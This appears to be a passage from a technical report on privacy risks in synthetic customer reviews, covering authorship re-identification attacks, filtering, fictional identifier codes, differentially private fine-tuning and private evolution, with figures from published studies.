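Picking one of the 132 influencers at random would be right 0.8% of the time, and always naming the most prolific one would be right about 5% of the time. Even the lowest result, 16.5%, is well above both, so rewriting a post in Hemingway's voice doesn't fully disguise who wrote it. The literary prompt made Gemini's and DeepSeek's posts harder to trace. It made no clear difference for GPT-4o, where the gap of 1.2 percentage points could easily be chance in samples of this size.

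Tari and Iamnitchi conclude that synthetic posts leak more when they resemble the real ones more closely. The easiest and hardest sets to trace fit this conclusion. Gemini with examples, the easiest, reproduced 17 of the topics in the real posts, while DeepSeek with literary authors, the hardest, reproduced five. The sets in between fit it less closely, because the classifier did about equally well on GPT-4o with examples, which reproduced 14 topics, and DeepSeek with examples, which reproduced five. Six sets of posts are too few to establish how strong the relationship is.

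The classifier may also have relied more on what the influencers wrote about than on how they wrote. The posts included hashtags, web addresses and the names of tagged accounts, so an influencer who always tags the same partner or clothing brand is easy to identify. On real posts, a simpler classifier that used only vocabulary was right 58% of the time, while one that used measures such as sentence length, punctuation and the number of emojis was right 32% of the time.

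Most reviewers would be much harder to trace this way. The influencers had published an average of almost 900 posts each, often in a deliberate personal style, and the attacker had only 132 people to choose from. Accuracy on real posts was lower with all 132 (81%) than with the most prolific quarter (90%). A large shop has millions of customers, and many have written only one review, so a classifier has no other reviews from which to learn their style.

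### Pooling many texts by one person

A customer who has written dozens of reviews is more exposed, because an attacker can study them together. In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) measured how much this helps the attacker. They took posts about financial hardship by 250 Reddit users, split each user's posts into two bundles, and replaced every post with a synthetic version. An attacker then tried to match each bundle to the other one by the same user.

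The researchers compared three ways of disguising the author. KiP is a language model trained to hide a writer's style, and JAMDEC writes new text around keywords from the original. Their own method summarises each post, writes several new versions of it, and chooses among them so that a user's two bundles look less like each other and more like other people's. The table shows how often the right user was among the attacker's top eight guesses. Random guessing would succeed 3.2% of the time (8 out of 250).

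| Posts in each bundle | Real posts | KiP | JAMDEC | Ma and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.6% | 17.6% | 8.4% | 2.9–3.6% |
| 2 | 81.2% | 38.4% | 14.0% | 3.8–7.3% |
| 4 | 98.0% | 63.6% | 27.2% | 9.1–11.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 86.4% | 41.6% | 28.4–31.8% |
| 16 | 100% | 97.8% | 74.8% | 60.7–63.7% |

The last column is a range because the researchers tried two language models. When their method protected a single post, the attacker could only guess who wrote it. With sixteen posts, the attacker's top eight candidates included the right user more than 60% of the time. A fourth tool, which uses a language model to rewrite each post separately, also did badly as the bundles grew. The users whose posts it rewrote were often nearly as easy to match as those whose posts had no protection.

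Pooling works because the quirks of individual posts tend to cancel out while a person's habits remain. Suppose the right user's similarity score on a single post averages half a standard deviation higher than a particular rival's. The right user then scores higher than that rival 69% of the time. Averaging 16 independent posts divides the random variation by √16 = 4, so the lead grows to two standard deviations and the right user scores higher 98% of the time. Real posts aren't fully independent, especially when someone keeps writing about the same problem, but the effect is similar.

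The link may come from content as well as style. The method is meant to preserve each post's meaning, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private topics and events can survive. If a user's illness comes up in both bundles of posts, it can connect them however well the method disguises the prose. The result also depends partly on the attack used. A second attack, which counted short runs of letters and words, ranked the right user in the top eight only 22–26% of the time with sixteen synthetic posts, compared with 79% for real ones.

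Matching two synthetic bundles shows that they come from the same person, but it doesn't reveal who that is. To identify the person, an attacker needs something they wrote under a known name. The researchers tested this with 500 journalists, matching synthetic versions of their tweets to their real news articles and synthetic versions of their articles to their real tweets. With the researchers' own method, the right journalist ranked among the top eight matches in 5–8% of cases. If all 500 were candidates, chance would be 1.6%. The synthetic text therefore kept only a faint trace of its author, perhaps because journalists don't tweet the way they write articles. A reviewer's real and synthetic reviews would be much more alike, but the researchers didn't test such a close comparison.

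An attacker also has to know which synthetic texts are based on the same person's reviews. If a retailer rewrites each customer's reviews and keeps them under one code so that analysts can follow the customer over time, the attacker can group them by code. If the retailer removes the codes and shuffles the reviews, the attacker has to work out the groups first.

### Text written to sound like one user

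Some software deliberately imitates a person's writing, and a shopping site could offer to draft a customer's next review in the style of her earlier ones. *Privacy-Personalization Trade-offs in LLMs* (Arefin and Hammad, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 was given the past tweets of 250 Twitter users and paraphrased one tweet for each. Two other language models then judged whether Claude's version or a human-written one suited the user better, and they chose Claude's 49.7% of the time on average.

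The researchers then had Claude rewrite the past tweets to remove demographic clues, cultural references, details of people's lives, niche interests and informal language. When Claude worked from these cleaned histories, the judges chose its version only 13.0% of the time. The two judges' individual rates were 3.6% and 22.4%, both far lower than before. Fifteen postgraduate students who compared examples from the two conditions showed the same pattern.

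Arefin and Hammad conclude that the same features that make text sound like a user can also identify the user. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, because they never tried to identify anyone from Claude's text. Some features could easily make text sound like a user without helping to identify them. For example, almost all the histories (98.8%) contained slang or other informal language. Removing it makes a tweet sound less like its author, but a feature that nearly everyone shares is little help in telling users apart. The researchers also removed all five kinds of feature together, so the drop to 13.0% doesn't show which of them mattered.

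Cleaning removed nearly all the cultural and niche references from the histories, but it was less effective on details of people's lives, including the relationships and family circumstances that reviewers also mention. These details appeared in 81.6% of the histories before cleaning and 48.4% afterwards, even though a second model had checked the results and sent failures back for another attempt. The researchers explain that people often reveal such things indirectly, and that removing every clue can damage the meaning.

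An imitation of someone's style can convince a reader, or a language model acting as one, and still fail a check by forensic software. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) reports, based partly on software that identifies who wrote a text, that models still struggle to copy the style of everyday authors from a few samples. According to *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026), such software also didn't mistake GPT-4o's rewrites in a chosen person's style for that person's own writing. But *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites an experiment in which more elaborate attacks with open models succeeded up to 78% of the time. Failed imitations are better for the person being imitated, since a poor copy of her style is less likely to be traced to her.

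### Which synthetic reviews lead back to a customer

All these tests of writing style start with synthetic text that has one real author. Rewritten reviews also have one, and software could match them to the originals by meaning, as Amin and colleagues did with newspaper comments and tweets. A retailer that rewrites thirty reviews by the Millbrook mother gives an attacker thirty chances to learn about her daughter, and enough text to study the mother's style. If a customer has written only one review, the facts in it put them at greater risk than its style does.

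A personalised draft also has one author, but if she posts it under her usual account, there is nothing to trace on that site. The draft could still help someone connect that account with another she keeps separate, such as one on a health forum. A model that adds typical details from her old reviews to every new one would make that easier.

When a model writes a review after seeing five examples from five customers, the question of who wrote it has no single right answer, even if Atwal and colleagues' test marks its style as unusual. The model may take a tall daughter from one example and a complaint about sleeves from another, and write in a tone that matches none of them. Mixing details can also create coincidental matches, for instance if the model moves the daughter from her real town to Millbrook.

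Tracing can still work when a synthetic record draws on several real ones. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026) tests this on tables of numbers rather than text, with methods that build each synthetic record from a real one and its nearest neighbours. When one of these methods, Avatar, used ten neighbours, an attack linked between a third and a half of the synthetic records to the real ones they started from. With 100 neighbours, it still linked 1–4%. In the largest dataset, which had about 20,000 records, it linked 4.06%, roughly 800 times the rate expected from guessing.

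The comparison with reviews is loose, because Avatar always starts from one real record and chooses neighbours that resemble it, while an operator can pick five unrelated reviews as examples. Still, it suggests that the choice of examples matters as well as their number. Five reviews of the same jeans by mothers of tall girls would hide each family less well than five reviews of different products. With any mix of reviews, one sentence copied whole from a single customer may be enough to identify her child.

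## Trials of ways to keep personal details out

The easiest way to keep personal details, such as a mention of a customer's daughter, out of a synthetic review is to tell the model not to include them. Stronger methods give the model fictional details to use, or limit mathematically how much any one real review can affect the output. Most of these methods make the text somewhat less realistic, though researchers have measured this loss in different ways and often on texts other than reviews.

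### Instructions and output filters

Models don't always follow such instructions, as the rewritten job postings showed. Even when they do, reviews that never mention family are easier to recognise as synthetic.

Zhao and Field measured how much personal information can leak without any protection. They gave a small Llama model three real court cases as examples and had it write a new one. Half of the outputs contained a direct identifier from the examples, and two-thirds contained a direct or indirect one.

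An operator can run a detector over each output, discard any that contain a private detail, and try again. If a share p of the outputs fails the check, the average number of attempts for each accepted text is

1 / (1 − p)

That is two attempts when half of the outputs fail and three when two-thirds do, so filtering is affordable.

But a filter removes only what its detector finds. In the test by Vats and colleagues, Presidio found just 7% of highly sensitive details. Filtering also reduces the share of long reviews, because they contain more personal details and are discarded more often. Suppose that 20% of the reviews are long, and that 26% of the long reviews and 6% of the short ones mention a child. Discarding every review that mentions a child cuts the share of long reviews to about 16%.

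### Rewriting health details with ChatGPT

A model can also rewrite a review to remove the sensitive parts. In *I was diagnosed with*, Alfieri, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) tried this on 28 Amazon reviews of a turmeric supplement. They chose 20 at random from reviews that a keyword search had flagged for health disclosures, and added eight they considered harmless. They asked GPT-4 to identify the health details, rewrite each review without them, and score both versions from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and informativeness.

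With a simple prompt, GPT-4 often overlooked complaints such as knee pain. With a longer prompt that didn't define sensitive information, it gave a review about shoulder pain a sensitivity score of 0 in every trial. The final prompt therefore explained that health information includes medical conditions, treatments and personal health experiences. GPT-4 then processed each review ten times.

| Average score | Original | Rewritten |
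|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, scored by people | 5.59 | 3.09 |
| Sensitivity, scored by GPT-4 | 4.66 | 0.58 |
| Informativeness, scored by people | 7.42 | 7.10 |
| Informativeness, scored by GPT-4 | 7.77 | 7.63 |

GPT-4 rated its own rewriting as having removed nearly all the sensitive content. The researchers, who did the human scoring themselves, thought more than half of it remained. Operators therefore shouldn't rely on a model to grade its own rewriting.

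One customer wrote that she had arthritis in her hands and left shoulder and had surgery on that shoulder two years earlier. GPT-4 changed this to "dealt with joint discomfort". Another wrote of taking turmeric since they had cancer for the first time, more than ten years before, and GPT-4 changed this to "for quite some time". These versions reveal less, but they are also less useful to a shopper with arthritis or cancer. GPT-4 also tended to correct spelling and grammar, which made the reviews less like what customers write.

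Details about relatives were particularly hard to handle. The final prompt asked for health information about the author, and GPT-4's scores were unstable for a review about a husband's knee. In an earlier prompt, the researchers' example answer changed a daughter with cancer into a daughter who uses the supplement "as part of her treatment". The new wording hides the diagnosis but still reveals that the customer has an ill daughter.

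### Fictional details in place of real ones

Zhao and Field tried to keep real details out by giving the model false ones to use instead. They list each real document's names, places and other identifiers by type, in what they call a control code. The prompt contains three real documents, each with its code, followed by a code made up of invented details. The model then writes a document to match the invented code. A stricter version also blocks the model from producing any identifier in the three real codes.

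They also fine-tuned a model on pairs of codes and documents. One variant masks the private words during training and adds a penalty meant to steer the model away from them. However, the penalty as printed shrinks when the model assigns more probability to the real identifiers, which is the opposite of what the researchers describe.

The table shows results for the court cases when experts had marked the identifiers. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the source text, and a score of 1 means the same words in the same order. MAUVE compares the embeddings of real and synthetic texts, and a higher score means the two sets are more alike.

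| Method | Outputs with a direct identifier | Outputs with a direct or indirect identifier | ROUGE-L | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real examples, no protection | 50.0% | 66.7% | 0.43 | 0.78 |
| Fictional codes in the prompt | 3.3% | 27.3% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Fictional codes, real identifiers blocked | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuning with codes | 3.9% | 2.7% | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning with codes and masking | 2.6% | 3.2% | 0.10 | 0.83 |
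| Differentially private fine-tuning, ε = 8 | 1.6% | Not reported | 0.13 | 0.70 |

For reviews, the figures that include indirect identifiers matter most. Fictional codes alone left an identifier in more than a quarter of the outputs, while blocking the real identifiers cut that to under 1%. But blocking left the story around the identifiers in place. Overlap with the source text stayed high, at 0.36, so someone who had read the original might still recognise it.

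Blocking also depends on finding the identifiers. When Presidio, rather than experts, marked them, 0.8% of the outputs contained a direct identifier and MAUVE fell to 0.62. The researchers suggest that Presidio sometimes mistook ordinary words for identifiers, so the program blocked words the model needed.

With a larger Llama model, 3.6% of the outputs contained a direct identifier despite the blocking. Zhao and Field suspect that this model had memorised the court cases, which are public, during its original training. That explains why it might generate a real name, but not how the name got past the block. Differences in capitalisation, which they mention elsewhere as a weakness, seem a more likely cause.

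Invented details can also remove the correlations that make a dataset useful. If the program picks a child's height at random, a synthetic review may complain that extra-large sleeves are too short for a girl of 4'6". A retailer couldn't use such reviews to find out why tall customers return clothes.

### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

The methods described so far protect only the details that someone has thought to look for. Differential privacy limits how much a whole review can influence the model, including details that no detector would flag.

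Ordinary fine-tuning proceeds in many small steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of reviews and calculates a gradient, which is the set of changes that would make those reviews more probable. The private version works like this:

1. The program calculates a separate gradient, gᵢ, for each review. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to that length, which is called clipping: gᵢ × min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖).
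2. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C. It uses the noisy total to update the model.
3. Accounting software tracks how much privacy each step uses up. The operator chooses σ in advance so that ε is no higher than its target when training ends.

Suppose C and σ are both 1. If 400 reviews in a batch say that some jeans run small, their gradients point in roughly the same direction and can add up to about 400, while the noise is about 1. The Millbrook mother's review can contribute at most 1, so the noise largely hides it. The model learns that the jeans run small but learns very little about her daughter.

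Besides ε, the guarantee usually has a second number, δ, which is a small allowance for failure added to the limit.

After training, the operator can generate any number of reviews without weakening the guarantee, as long as no later step uses the real reviews again.

In *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy*, Yue, Inan and colleagues (2022) tested differential privacy on 1.9 million Yelp reviews, with ε = 4 and δ of about one in 27 million. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models, now very old, and used them to generate 100,000 reviews. They then trained other models on the generated reviews to predict star ratings and business categories.

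| Training data | Star rating accuracy | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Real reviews | 73.3% | 77.5% |
| Synthetic reviews from GPT-2 Large, no privacy | 70.9% | 75.8% |
| Synthetic reviews from GPT-2 Large, ε = 4 | 69.4% | 75.7% |

Most of the loss came from using synthetic reviews at all. The privacy protection added only 1.5 percentage points to the loss for ratings and 0.1 for categories. It affected realism more, lowering MAUVE from 0.72 to 0.61. The private reviews were also slightly shorter on average.

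The researchers planted five fake reviews containing details such as a street address. Even with 100 copies of each review, none of the details appeared in the private model's output, while four of the five appeared in the output of a model without protection. The extra copies still made the true details rank higher among 10,000 similar alternatives, ordered by the probability the private model gave each one. The average rank was 969th with 100 copies and 3,926th with one.

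That trace is consistent with the guarantee, which applies to a single review. For 30 reviews by the same customer, an ε of 4 can grow to 120, which gives almost no protection. *How to DP-fy Your Data* observes that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss what unit they protect, which suggests that they protect single texts. A retailer should instead limit how many reviews each customer contributes and apply the guarantee to all of a customer's reviews together.

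### What happens to details that many people share

Yue and colleagues also tested a detail that isn't tied to any particular person. They had a version of GPT-3 write differently worded reviews that mention beautiful Van Gogh paintings in a restaurant, and added these reviews to the Yelp data.

| Reviews added | Share of source data | Share of output, no privacy | Share of output, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
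| 100 | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.053% | 0.194% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.526% | 3.002% | 1.698% |

With privacy protection, the paintings disappeared when 100 reviews mentioned them, but appeared about three times as often as in the source data when 10,000 did. One model wrote the added reviews, so they may have been more alike than reviews by 10,000 customers, which could have made the subject easier to learn.

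Private fine-tuning will keep the phrase "my daughter" because it is much more common than mentions of Van Gogh paintings. A detail shared by only 100 families, such as a daughter over six feet tall, may disappear even though it wouldn't identify any one of them. People with unusual needs may be the most likely to disappear from the synthetic data. The method also did less well on a million pieces of Microsoft customer feedback when software had to distinguish 45 classes. Accuracy was 72% with real feedback, 56% with synthetic feedback and 54% with private synthetic feedback.

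### Newer results from clinical notes

In 2025, Wu and colleagues applied private fine-tuning to hospital discharge notes, using Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters. Their method, Term2Note, divides each note into up to six sections and extracts the medical terms from each. The model then writes a new section around those terms.

The terms also need protection, because more than half of the notes contained a term found in no other note. In sections such as medication, over 96% of notes had a unique combination of terms, much as a child's age, height and clothing size can be unique together. The researchers therefore developed an optional step that adds noise to the terms before the model uses them.

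The Llama model's synthetic notes had a MAUVE score of 0.46 without protection, 0.37 with both the terms and the notes protected at ε = 8, and 0.31 at ε = 2. The researchers also trained software to assign diagnosis codes. Its F1 score was 57.0 when trained on real notes, 52.3 when trained on synthetic notes protected at ε = 8, 51.9 at ε = 2, and 49.2 without protection. Since the unprotected synthetic notes gave the lowest score, a test on only 204 notes is probably too small to measure precisely how much privacy protection affects the score.

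Writing each note section by section made the biggest difference. When the model wrote each note all at once instead, MAUVE fell from 0.53 to 0.02 in a version that protected the notes but used the real diagnosis codes. Product reviews are short and have no fixed sections, so they would gain little from this method.

Two doctors each checked 20 synthetic notes for clinical errors. One found no problem in 45% of the notes, while the other reported mistakes such as describing omeprazole, a stomach medicine, as an antibiotic. A similar error in a product review might be praise for a feature the product doesn't have.

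Private fine-tuning can also be combined with a stronger model. In *KnowledgeSG* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), a hospital or bank fine-tunes a small model with differential privacy and sends a server only the changes to the model. There, the small model writes synthetic questions, and a larger specialist model selects the best ones and answers them. In a test on medical data, an attacker tried to choose the missing name in a text from 64 candidates. The attacker succeeded 97% of the time against a model fine-tuned on the real data and 0.9% of the time against KnowledgeSG, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. Another way of making synthetic data, without differential privacy, scored 1.5%, so the test shows that training on synthetic text hid the names, but not that differential privacy was necessary.

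### Letting real reviews vote

Private fine-tuning needs access to a model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI don't provide. It is also expensive. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 2*, avoid both problems with private evolution, in which a public model writes all the text and the real reviews only help to choose among the results:

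1. The model writes thousands of reviews from prompts that contain no private data, such as a request for a review of a steakhouse.
2. For each real review, the program finds the synthetic review with the closest embedding and gives it one vote.
3. The program adds random noise to every vote total and keeps the synthetic reviews with the highest totals.
4. The model writes variations of those reviews, for instance by paraphrasing them, and the program repeats the vote.

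The Millbrook mother's vote might go to a synthetic review about a tall daughter, but the model wrote that review without seeing her review, and one vote hardly matters. In a later experiment with 1.9 million Yelp reviews, *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used noise with a standard deviation of about 15 votes for ε = 1. With 5,000 synthetic reviews in each round, the average review would receive about 380 votes, so the noise would hide a single customer's vote without hiding which reviews are popular.

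Xie and colleagues trained software on 5,000 synthetic Yelp reviews from each method.

| Source of the synthetic reviews | Star rating accuracy | Category accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no votes from real reviews | 62.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-3.5, private evolution, ε = 1 | 66.8% | 74.7% |
| GPT-2 Large, private fine-tuning, ε = 1 | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The votes improved accuracy by 4.5 percentage points for ratings and 1 point for categories. The rest of the accuracy came from GPT-3.5's earlier training. For a common kind of review, a company might therefore do nearly as well without using its customers' data.

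Private evolution also took much less computing time. To produce 100,000 reviews with GPT-2 Large, private fine-tuning took about 1,770 hours on a graphics processor, while private evolution took between 27 and 139 hours, depending on how many variations the model wrote.

The weakness of private evolution is that it uses the real reviews only to choose among texts the public model can write. When Wu and colleagues tried it on hospital notes, the results scored just 0.01 on MAUVE, a measure of similarity to real text. Three doctors who compared pairs of notes preferred the private evolution notes 12% of the time, compared with 52–54% for notes from Term2Note. *How to DP-fy Your Data* concludes that private fine-tuning gives the best synthetic text when there is enough data and computing power. Neither method protects people whose words were in the model's original training data.

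Later work builds on the voting. *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* tests a version that also draws on public Google reviews. The privacy guarantee covers the people who wrote the private Yelp reviews but not those who wrote the Google ones. *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026) analyses the process mathematically as a way of grouping similar records. *Soft Voting for Policy-Aware Private Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that all-or-nothing votes can't treat small changes to a person's record as less sensitive than large ones, because even a small change either leaves the vote where it is or moves it completely. Its experiments use tables of data, so it is unclear how much reviews would benefit from softer votes.

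*InvisibleInk* (2025) offers another way to generate private text without private fine-tuning. Its published sample reviews sound fluent but strange. One describes "a new coffee shop led by a chatbot", and another praises the grilled Caesar wings. Neither mentions a relative or an illness, but two samples are too few to show how often such details appear.

### RPSG and its privacy guarantee

Ma and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs*, combine several kinds of protection in a method called RPSG. Unlike private evolution, it starts from the real texts:

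1. Software masks identifiers that have a recognisable form.
2. A summarising model writes ten more abstract versions of each text, and the program keeps five that are close to the original in meaning and tone.
3. The program scores the five for similarity to the original, adds random noise to the scores, and selects the highest.
4. A language model turns the selected version into a realistic text and then rephrases it.
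5. Filters discard the results most similar to the originals and those that a small test model finds most predictable. Software then masks identifiers again.

The researchers tried RPSG on medical abstracts and on Reddit posts about financial hardship. A detector found an identifier in 0.5–1.2% of the synthetic posts, depending on the language model. But the researchers measured these rates with no noise in step 3, so they don't show the effect of differential privacy. The detector, StarPII, was developed for computer code and is a poor test for the details that matter in reviews, such as a child's height.

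A more serious gap in the formal guarantee is that it covers only the choice in step 3. It treats the five candidates as given, although the summarising model wrote all of them from the private text. Suppose that all five describe a tall girl in Millbrook whose mother can't find jeans for her. With enough noise, the program would choose among them at random and the formula would indicate excellent privacy, but the result would still describe the girl, because every candidate was based on her mother's review. Private evolution avoids this problem because its candidates come from a model that has had no access to the private text.

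The calculation has smaller problems too. Ma and Rajtmajer state the guarantee for ε up to 1 but run experiments with ε as high as 4. They set the noise as if only one score could change, but all five depend on the same private text, so the standard calculation would require about 2.2 (√5) times as much noise. The filter in step 5 also compares the output with the private texts again, without adding noise.

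Yue and colleagues had already explained that turning each private text into one new text doesn't meet their standard, because the output depends too heavily on whether that private text was in the source data. RPSG may still hide a lot of private information in practice, but its ε doesn't measure how much.

Ma and Rajtmajer also ran membership inference attacks. With the Phi-4 model and no noise, the AUCs for the Reddit posts were between 0.50 and 0.54, close to chance. But one attack reached 0.79 against private evolution with GPT-4o-mini. Private evolution never shows the private posts to the model, so the attack may have been detecting something other than copied text, which makes the results of these attacks hard to interpret.

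The effect on usefulness is similarly unclear. The researchers trained a small model on synthetic Reddit posts and tested how often it predicted the next word of a real post. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the synthetic posts, RPSG scored 33% without noise and 25% with noise at ε = 4, while private evolution's score rose from 20% to 32%. Adding noise shouldn't improve the results that much, so the experiments probably differed in some other way.

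Private fine-tuning of GPT-2 scored only about 5% in this test at every finite ε, compared with 24% without noise. The source data contained only 8,948 posts, and the noise is much harder to overcome with thousands of texts than with the 1.9 million Yue and colleagues used. A small shop would probably do better with private evolution.

### Protecting customers or avoiding personal language

Differential privacy suits a company that wants to protect the people in its data, rather than one that only wants text that doesn't sound personal. Synthetic reviews produced with it may still include "my daughter" about as often as real reviews do, but the phrase reveals almost nothing about any particular family.

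A filter serves the second aim but can fail badly at the first. For example, software might remove every kinship term from a rewritten review but leave in that a girl of six foot one can't find jeans in Millbrook. A neighbour could recognise her as easily as if the word "daughter" were still there.

A retailer that wants to share what its customers wrote should therefore use private fine-tuning or private evolution, with the guarantee applied to each customer. It must also consider people who appear in other customers' reviews. If the girl's mother, father and aunt have all written about her, removing any one relative's reviews leaves the other two's descriptions in the data. The guarantee for the girl is then about three times weaker than for a customer nobody else mentions.

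A developer who fills a test version of a shopping site with invented reviews has no customers' data to protect, as long as the prompt contains no real reviews. Telling the model to avoid family and health, then checking the reviews against a word list, is usually enough. It does little harm if the check occasionally misses a phrase like "my husband". The model could still repeat something from its training data, so the developer should also search for names, addresses and phone numbers.

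A company that wants both kinds of protection can generate the reviews with differential privacy and then filter them. Filtering with a fixed word list doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the list uses no customer data, but deleting every synthetic review that resembles a real customer's does, because the deletions depend on that data.
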